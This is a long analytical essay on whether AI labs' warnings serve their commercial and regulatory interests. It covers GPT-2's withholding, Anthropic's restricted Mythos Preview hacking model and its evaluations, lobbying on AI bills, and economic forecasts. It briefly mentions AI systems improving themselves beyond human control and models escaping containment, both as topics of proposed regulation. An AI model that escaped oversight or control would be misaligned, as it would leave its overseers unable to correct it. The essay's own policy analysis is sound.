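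Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. But by the time OpenAI published the full model in November, it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of how the model might help with spam and phishing.

OpenAI could have missed some misuse of GPT-2, because machine-written text is hard to spot. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If one in 100 posts on a website were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Still, a half-size model and a full-size copy had both been free to download since August, and nobody had reported a serious case.

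### OpenAI's new company and Microsoft's money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. On 11 March 2019, 25 days after announcing GPT-2, it introduced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors (OpenAI, 2019). It said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. On 22 July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019).

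The GPT-2 headlines can't have caused OpenAI's change of form, because it had already formed the new company. The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI was about to ask for billions when newspapers around the world reported that it had a program supposedly too powerful to share. But in its court battle with Musk, OpenAI (2025) said it had formed the partnership in Delaware on 19 September 2018, almost five months before the GPT-2 announcement. Its founders had agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm, and in 2018 the board was looking for a structure that could attract $10 billion. A court filing is one side's account, but anyone can check the partnership's formation date.

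The warnings about GPT-2 might still have helped the new company raise money. The best evidence on this is an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, which was released in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale", according to Fortune (2024). Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief with the comment that it explained "why I want us to do this" (Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*, partly redacted). Because these messages were private, they are better evidence of motive than any press release. Fear of Google motivated the executives. GPT-2 itself may have helped, since OpenAI's announcement of the deal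 listed "writing text (2019)" among the yearly advances in AI, but a demonstration that the model worked would have had the same effect without any talk of danger.

The timing shows that OpenAI had a strong motive to seek attention in February 2019, but not that the company withheld GPT-2 for that reason or that investors paid more because it withheld the model. Useful evidence would include an internal message about the publicity, or a statement from an investor who gave the withheld model as a reason for investing.

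Keeping GPT-2 private also cost OpenAI no revenue, because it had no product to sell and normally gave its research away, though it lost some goodwill among researchers. In June 2020 the company launched GPT-3 and, instead of publishing the model, gave developers access to it through a platform. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* studies this change alongside GPT-2's staged release. A lab can charge for access only while people can't download the model, so from 2020 OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold its models. But it had released the full GPT-2 for free in November 2019, which would be odd if secrecy had been a commercial plan from the beginning.

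### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, the company announced a model it would not put on general sale.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A vulnerability is a weakness in a piece of software, and an exploit is a way of using that weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't, such as running an intruder's commands. An attacker usually needs both. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos Preview had found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It did this without step-by-step human direction, and it could chain several flaws into one attack.

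Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies that reported on their experience with it. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on.

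Most outside experts couldn't try the model, which made the announcement hard to judge. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who said it "smells overhyped". This expert didn't doubt some of the results, but reasonably asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of *The AI Con*, criticized such warnings more broadly. She told the BBC that they were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

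Some doubts came from comparisons with other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, and its launch had caused no disaster. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, said that even small open models could recognise several flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one. AISLE also benefits if customers believe they don't need Anthropic, but its claim was specific enough for others to check.

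Other groups thought the warning was right. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. 80,000 Hours, the organisation of podcast host Rob Wiblin, put out an alarmed video within days of the announcement. Wiblin later reviewed the case in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put his own view at "50/50".

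### What the tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a "step up" over earlier models, above all in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulated network, "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. As Quinn emphasised, AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

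The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and plotted its trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked closer than they were for two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, so both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Newer, harder tests separated the two models clearly. Most of the index measures the ability to build exploits, so Anthropic's claim about that ability has held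 up well.

Epoch was much less sure how good the model was at finding flaws in the first place, because it had no test hard enough to measure this. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could mean that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws, or that Anthropic's credits had paid for much more searching. In the second case, an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

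The curl project is a useful test of Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already run several AI tools on their code, which a huge number of other programs use. The model reported five vulnerabilities, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems any better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

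The partners' reports deserve some skepticism because the partners had free or subsidised use of the model. Palo Alto Networks, which said that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, also sells protection against hackers and gains when customers fear them. Mozilla and AWS have less obvious reasons to flatter Anthropic, and curl's maintainers evidently had none.

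Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until it is fixed. In May, Anthropic reported that the open-source scan had found 6,202 vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical. Outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and judged about 91% to be real and 62% to be as serious as claimed. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, across 113 projects.

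VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings are real, citing the low number and the fact that the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. The inference is shaky because a duplicate is often a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, may not have time to deal with so many reports. The count is much better evidence about the value of Project Glasswing than about the model's skill. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could get ahead, and after about five months they hadn't got very far on open-source software. Commercial partners did more. Palo Alto Networks issued over five times its usual number of patches in one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to Anthropic.

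### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than the Preview, and launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes the safeguards, which send some requests to a weaker model.

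The direct cost of the restriction was therefore nine weeks of sales plus the credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than their $100 million face value, which is what customers would pay for the use, not what Anthropic spends on chips and electricity to provide it. Credits are also a normal way to win business, since engineers at AWS or Mozilla who have spent months building the model into their security work will probably keep using it after the credits run out. If Anthropic didn't have enough chips to run such a large model for everybody, the lost sales would have been smaller.

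Withholding Claude Mythos Preview brought Anthropic attention, introductions to some of the world's largest software buyers, and a reputation as the careful supplier. Outsiders can't estimate what these were worth, so they can't tell whether the decision cost the company more than it earned. It cost Anthropic more than withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI in 2019, because Anthropic already had customers who would have paid for the model immediately. But a lab that expected to sell a filtered version by summer could have made the same choice for purely commercial reasons.

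Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, calls the labs' warnings "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*, which accompanied his opinion piece in The New York Times. He was responding to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper saying that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the labs believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to explain what their products do, justify the costs and promise not to cause a catastrophe, like any other company.

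Newport's argument is strong against companies that issue warnings without changing what they do. But his two options leave out a lab that believes the danger is real and that it can reduce it by staying in the race, a belief that may be self-serving. His argument also fits Mythos Preview badly. A carmaker that discovers a fire risk is supposed to announce it, hold back the truck and get the faulty ones repaired, and Anthropic did something fairly close to that. Under Newport's rules, Anthropic would have had to describe the benefits of a model that can break into browsers and keep quiet about the rest, which would have left browser makers worse off.

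Newport also has to attract readers, and the anger in his essay probably helps. That doesn't weaken his complaint that the warnings cause anxiety, which would matter even if every warning were sincere.

### How far each danger came true

OpenAI warned that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam. It looked for such misuse for nine months and found almost none, even though anyone could download a full-size copy for three of those months. A warning that leads people to take precautions can prevent the harm and then look like a false alarm, but by August there were no precautions left. The test was therefore fair, and the danger from this particular model was small, as Rao had said in February.

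The danger from the broader class of systems was real. Machine-written spam and fake articles became common in the 2020s, once far better models were in general use. Brundage's distinction between GPT-2 and its successors mattered a great deal, but OpenAI's announcement had blurred it.

Within about two months, others had measured the ability Anthropic warned about. Mythos Preview builds exploits much better than its predecessors. Its advantage in finding flaws is smaller, or at least unproven, because earlier models were already good at this. Epoch concluded that the hacking skills of the Mythos family "aren't just 'hype'", and that if they became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. On the evidence so far, Anthropic's claim came much closer to the truth than OpenAI's.

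The restriction itself makes it hard to know whether Mythos Preview would have caused great harm on open sale, because few people ever had it and the version that Anthropic put on general sale came with filters. Attacks by criminals using other companies' models don't settle the question. The flaws that Anthropic's open-source scan found and that remain unfixed may provide some evidence. If attackers with similar tools exploit them before maintainers fix them, Anthropic's warning will look more credible, but Project Glasswing will look less effective.

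## Extinction warnings and calls for regulation

A doom claim that led to a favorable law could be worth far more to a lab than headlines about a withheld model, because the law would also govern what its competitors may sell. People who suspect the labs of seeking such a law usually point to two events in May 2023.

### Altman's testimony and the extinction statement

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate his industry. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, began by telling a subcommittee that safe AI "offers tremendous possibilities for humanity". In person he proposed that companies should have to pass tests and get a licence before releasing powerful models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. A new federal agency would issue the licences and could revoke them.

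GeekWire (2023) reported Altman's view that oversight should focus on the few developers able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. That proposal does not seem meant to shut out start-ups, though lawmakers could later lower the threshold to cover smaller developers.

The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported it, while Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI instead. IBM is a large company with many lawyers, so size alone doesn't make a company want licences.

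Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". More than 350 people signed at first. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Dario Amodei. Bill Gates and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also signed, but Yann LeCun did not.

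The statement doesn't mention licences or any other rule, so it can't raise a rival's costs by itself. It could help the labs only by making lawmakers more receptive to proposals like the one Altman had made two weeks earlier.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Critics who make this argument often borrow a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, meant to explain why companies sometimes welcome costly regulation. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of American laws that stopped shops selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could support them quietly.

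Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the model to AI three weeks after Altman's testimony. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), his Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers set out to curb banks that were "too big to fail" and the largest banks ended up larger.

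The argument has five steps:

1. The heads of large labs warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Scientists and campaigners who sincerely believe this repeat it, which makes it respectable.
3. Lawmakers respond with licences, tests or audits, and ask the labs how to write them.
4. The rules cost every developer about the same, so small ones struggle to pay.
5. The large labs face fewer competitors and can charge more.

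Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in start-ups, worries most about how regulation would affect open-source models, which anyone can download and change. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with such models. Licensing suits models that run on a company's own servers, because a regulator that withdraws a licence cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. The developer of an open-source model might therefore never get a licence, however small the fee.

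Hinton replied that his departure from Google didn't fit Ng's theory. That is a good answer to the suggestion that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't affect Yandle's model, in which the Baptists are sincere and may even be right about drink. Andreessen and Ng also have a stake, since both make money when start-ups can release models cheaply.

Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the labs might want protection now partly because they are probably unprofitable and face competition from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, expects the companies to seek rules that hurt smaller and foreign rivals while leaving their own surveillance and pollution alone. Bode's prediction differs from Andreessen's because Bode thinks the danger is too little regulation.

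The details of a rule are better evidence of capture than the motives of its supporters. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require expensive scrubbers even at new power stations that burned clean coal. Environmentalists supported the requirement. So did eastern producers of dirty coal, because it removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. A captured AI law would probably have a similar provision that does little for safety and a lot for the companies that asked for it.

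### What the companies did about actual bills

Since 2023, lawmakers have written enough bills that we can check what the companies want. In the table, the EU's code is a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, and federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws.

| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Lobbied to weaken the draft; signed the 2025 code | Signed the 2025 code | Lobbied to weaken the draft; signed the code with reservations | Criticised the rules; refused to sign the code |
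| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Opposed | Asked for a narrower bill, then gave it qualified support | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Supported it at signing | Voiced doubts, then supported it | Did not endorse | Belonged to an alliance that called it unworkable |
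| Federal pre-emption of state laws | Sought it in 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025; drafted a narrower version in 2026 | Sought it in 2025 | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |

OpenAI's record casts doubt on the idea that it wanted strict rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time, showed that the company told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. In May 2025 Altman asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier.

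SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the simplest version of the capture argument were right, the biggest labs should have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Ng and Andreessen's firm. Defenders of the capture argument can reply that the bill would have exposed developers to lawsuits over disasters, which would worry a rich company more than a poor one, and that an incumbent would prefer rules that consist mostly of paperwork. The opposition is therefore strong evidence against the claim that labs would welcome any strict rule, but it leaves open whether they want rules that suit them.

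Anthropic has supported more legislation than the others, which made it the main target. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing".

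Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) found reason to accuse both sides of hypocrisy. Sacks and others on the White House team come from wealthy Silicon Valley investment circles, while Anthropic says it fears advanced AI and raises billions to build it. Axios also noted that Anthropic called the proposed ban on state laws "too blunt" and then endorsed California's SB 53. That law required little new of Anthropic, because it mainly made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic already published such plans.

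Step three of the argument, in which frightened lawmakers pass the rules, has mostly not happened in Washington. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The government's restraint also came partly from the industry. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described wealthy technology leaders talking the president out of acting in May. Trump and Congress were still in no hurry after the AI chiefs called for rules in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

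*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of regulatory capture, draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems lawmakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Extinction warnings could work through agenda-setting by drawing lawmakers' attention away from other problems, which is a more careful form of the distraction claim. But the study reports expert opinion, and 17 interviews can't show how often companies influence policy in these ways.

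### Who bears the cost

Safety rules tend to favour large firms because much of the cost is the same for every firm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law makes each developer employ 30 safety staff at $400,000 a year, run $5 million of tests and pay $3 million for an outside audit. The total of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab with revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. The start-up would probably have to close or sell itself to a larger company.

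American states have dealt with this by exempting the start-up. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the same figure for New York. Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Under a $500 million threshold, the start-up in the example pays nothing and the giant's share doesn't change, so the burden is heaviest for a firm that has just passed the threshold. If its revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million, it spends the whole increase on compliance.

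A threshold can also be based on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model above 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", regardless of how much its maker earns. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that governments disagree on such definitions, and that such details have delayed legislation before.

Sacks objects to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that its bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The cost of computing supports his prediction. A chip typical of those labs used in 2024 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice.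 At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour, an amount many start-ups can raise.

A test of company size largely removes the problem. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposals covered a developer only if it had crossed 10²⁵ operations and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported that Amodei had repeatedly insisted that rules should spare smaller companies away from the frontier. A start-up with a $14 million model would fall far short of both sums, though one that had raised billions before making any sales could meet the spending test.

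Exempting small developers carries its own risk. Safety advocates point out that people can download small models and strip out their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Lawmakers have so far chosen to cover only incumbents, which leaves that risk unaddressed but avoids the advantage incumbents would gain from a law covering everybody. This is the opposite of what the capture argument predicts.

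Stricter rules would pose a greater danger to competition. Amodei wrote earlier in 2026 that transparency was no longer enough and that the United States should test frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Fortune (2026), reporting another attack by Sacks in August, responded that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. They do, but Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, partly because certifying a new one is expensive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made a similar point about AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, unlike start-ups, already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

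### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company's own legal text is better evidence of what it wants than a speech. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine the labs, which could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result.

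*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026 whose duties vary with the developer's size (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. One lawyer quoted by Hashim expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm of releasing the model.

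Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. An earlier House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's version would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The laws it would replace include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Amodei had listed as laws Anthropic helped to pass. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that pre-emption should be "surgical", and the fuller framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would have left states with their full powers unless Congress passed a strong law. Critics of the draft clearly did not consider it a strong law.

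Anthropic's leaked draft bill looks much more like regulatory capture than anything in the 2023 testimony, although it was hardly aimed at start-ups. Hashim thinks the company wants protection from a hostile administration that had already harmed it. That motive is understandable after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, but it still makes the rules weaker. Hashim also thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the bill.

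Sacks said the bill would burden too many companies, while the safety advocates said it would barely restrain Anthropic. Both could be right, because a bill can require reports and audits from many developers and still make it nearly impossible to stop a dangerous model. An established lab would have little trouble complying with such a law.

### Amodei's November 2026 proposals

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei set out principles for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that they now need to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.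 Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test each model, and the government could block its release or training. Evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would delay the use of a much stronger model to improve its successors, and another rule would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs whose product is a single family of models, and that they can't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an assessment cost $1 million, a lab that trained four models a year would pay $4 million, while a firm that adapted 200 small models for clients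 would pay $200 million. The objection is strong against a law that covers those 200 models. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, so whether the objection applies to a bill based on them depends on how the bill defines "frontier".

Requiring risk assessments, tests and resident evaluators favours large labs over medium-sized ones, for the reason Sacks gives. It may also favour Anthropic over other large labs. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and waits 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, so a law would impose burdens on its rivals that Anthropic already partly bears. Amodei can fairly answer that the law is meant to bind rivals, since he thinks a single company that doesn't take such precautions could endanger the public.

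Another problem with testing is that the testers need to know about as much as the labs. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a related difficulty with OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules, which lists duties without saying that they must be carried out in order or what must be in place first. If testing becomes compulsory before the government has enough experts, officials will have to rely on the labs for advice, which is how an agency gradually comes to see things as an industry does.

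The waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days, would slow the leader most. Followers could keep using weaker models for their research while the leader's best one sat idle, so this part of the plan is a poor way to protect an incumbent. The effect of the industry-wide speed limit is harder to judge because it depends on how the limit is defined. If the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, a follower scores 90, and each may gain ten points a year, the leader can stay ten points ahead indefinitely. If nobody may pass 110 that year, the follower can catch up. The first version would considerably favor whichever company was ahead when the law took effect.

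Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, a ban on remote access to data centres for Chinese firms and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. These measures would hurt the cheap competitors that Stoller describes. Distillation lets a rival copy some of an expensive model's ability for much less than it cost to develop, so the American labs would gain from a crackdown even if it did nothing for safety. Amodei argues that a slowdown at home is dangerous if China uses the time to overtake. This is a serious argument, but he is also asking the government to restrain Anthropic's competitors abroad in return for accepting restraints at home.

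A large lab has the most to lose from the government's power to block a model. Amodei's essay would extend that power beyond product releases to training and internal use, and calls for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Congress may soon have to define that process. Democrats take control of both houses in January, though one professor told Stanton that Trump would veto anything they passed. If Anthropic's next draft bill again requires the government to prove its case to a court that must weigh the company's losses, it will offer much less than the essay promised.

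## Economic forecasts from consultancies and banks

Banks and consultancies make dramatic claims about AI's economic effects and rarely warn about extinction. They usually publish a method with their figures, so outsiders can check how they reached them.

Three forecasts are especially well known. In 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC predicted that AI could make the world economy up to 14% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, according to Summerfield's *AI to drive GDP growth*. In March 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation and eventually raise world output by 7%. Later that year the consultancy McKinsey also estimated the economic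 value of generative AI.

| Forecast | Yearly gain | Share of world output | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Up to $15.7 trillion | Up to 14% | 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Almost $7 trillion | 7% | Over ten years, starting once about half of businesses use AI |
| McKinsey, 2023 | $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion | About 2% to 4% | No date; assumes businesses worldwide adopt 63 uses of AI |

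The three gains are of different kinds. More than half of PwC's total comes from consumers buying more, and $6.6 trillion comes from higher productivity, according to fDi Intelligence's *PwC AI is a global economy game changer*. The productivity gain alone is about 6% of world output, close to Goldman's figure.

It is less clear what McKinsey's number measures. *Economic Forecast — GenAI Boom*, a news summary, treats it as an addition to the world economy, but McKinsey's *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year* describes it as value equivalent to corporate profits. If a company replaces $1 million of customer service work with $200,000 of software, its profit rises by $800,000, but the economy grows only if the people who lost the work produce something else.

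### How Goldman Sachs reached 7%

The Goldman economists built their estimate in six steps:

1. They took a US government database, O*NET, which describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations, and judged that AI could help with 13 of its 39 types of work activity, such as analysing data or doing paperwork.
2. O*NET grades the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 7. They assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They ruled out jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands.
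3. They added up the tasks and found that AI could do about a quarter of American work, including 46% of office administration but only 6% of construction. For the world they got 18%, which is where the 300 million jobs come from.
4. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks. That came to 7% of US jobs. Another 63% would get some help from AI, and 30% would hardly change.
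5. They combined the savings from replaced workers, the faster work of those who stayed, and the output of replaced workers in new jobs. The total was about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for ten years, which would double the recent American rate.
6. They extended this to other countries, which gave 1.4 points a year and the 7% headline.

The last step is puzzling because 1.4 points a year compounds to about 15% over ten years, roughly twice 7%, and the text doesn't explain the difference. The economists expected poorer countries to benefit later, which may account for some of it.

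Goldman's estimate depends heavily on the choice of level 4. If AI could manage only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost to US productivity growth would fall from 1.5 percentage points a year to 0.3. At level 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care in every US hospital, it would rise to 2.9. Over ten years, output per hour would be 3% higher at level 2, 16% higher at level 4 and 33% higher at level 6. If the world total moved in proportion, Goldman's 7% could range from 1.4% to 13.5%. Spreading the same gain over 20 years instead of ten would halve the yearly boost.

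The economists said the result was so uncertain that they left it out of the bank's own baseline forecasts. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* later gave a smaller estimate, that AI would add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034. But the press preferred the jobs figure and often changed its meaning, as in HR Reporter's *'Significant disruption': 300 million jobs at risk due to AI*. In most of those jobs, AI would do some of the tasks, and the economists expected it to help far more American workers than it replaced.

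### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, began with similar data on tasks and got a far smaller answer. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affected just under 5% of tasks by value and cut their cost by 14%, for example, productivity would rise by about two-thirds of 1%. Acemoglu's own ceiling is 0.66% over ten years. This is for total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and equipment. He expects US GDP to rise by somewhat more, 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

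Goldman's baseline for the United States is at least ten times as large as Acemoglu's. Part of the gap comes from the number of tasks. Putting Goldman's figure of a quarter of all work into Acemoglu's formula, with the same 14% saving, gives 3.5%. Most of the rest comes from Goldman's assumption that workers who use AI will keep getting 2 to 3 percentage points a year more productive for a decade, the annual rate that studies of early adopters had found. Those firms chose to adopt AI and probably had the most to gain from it.

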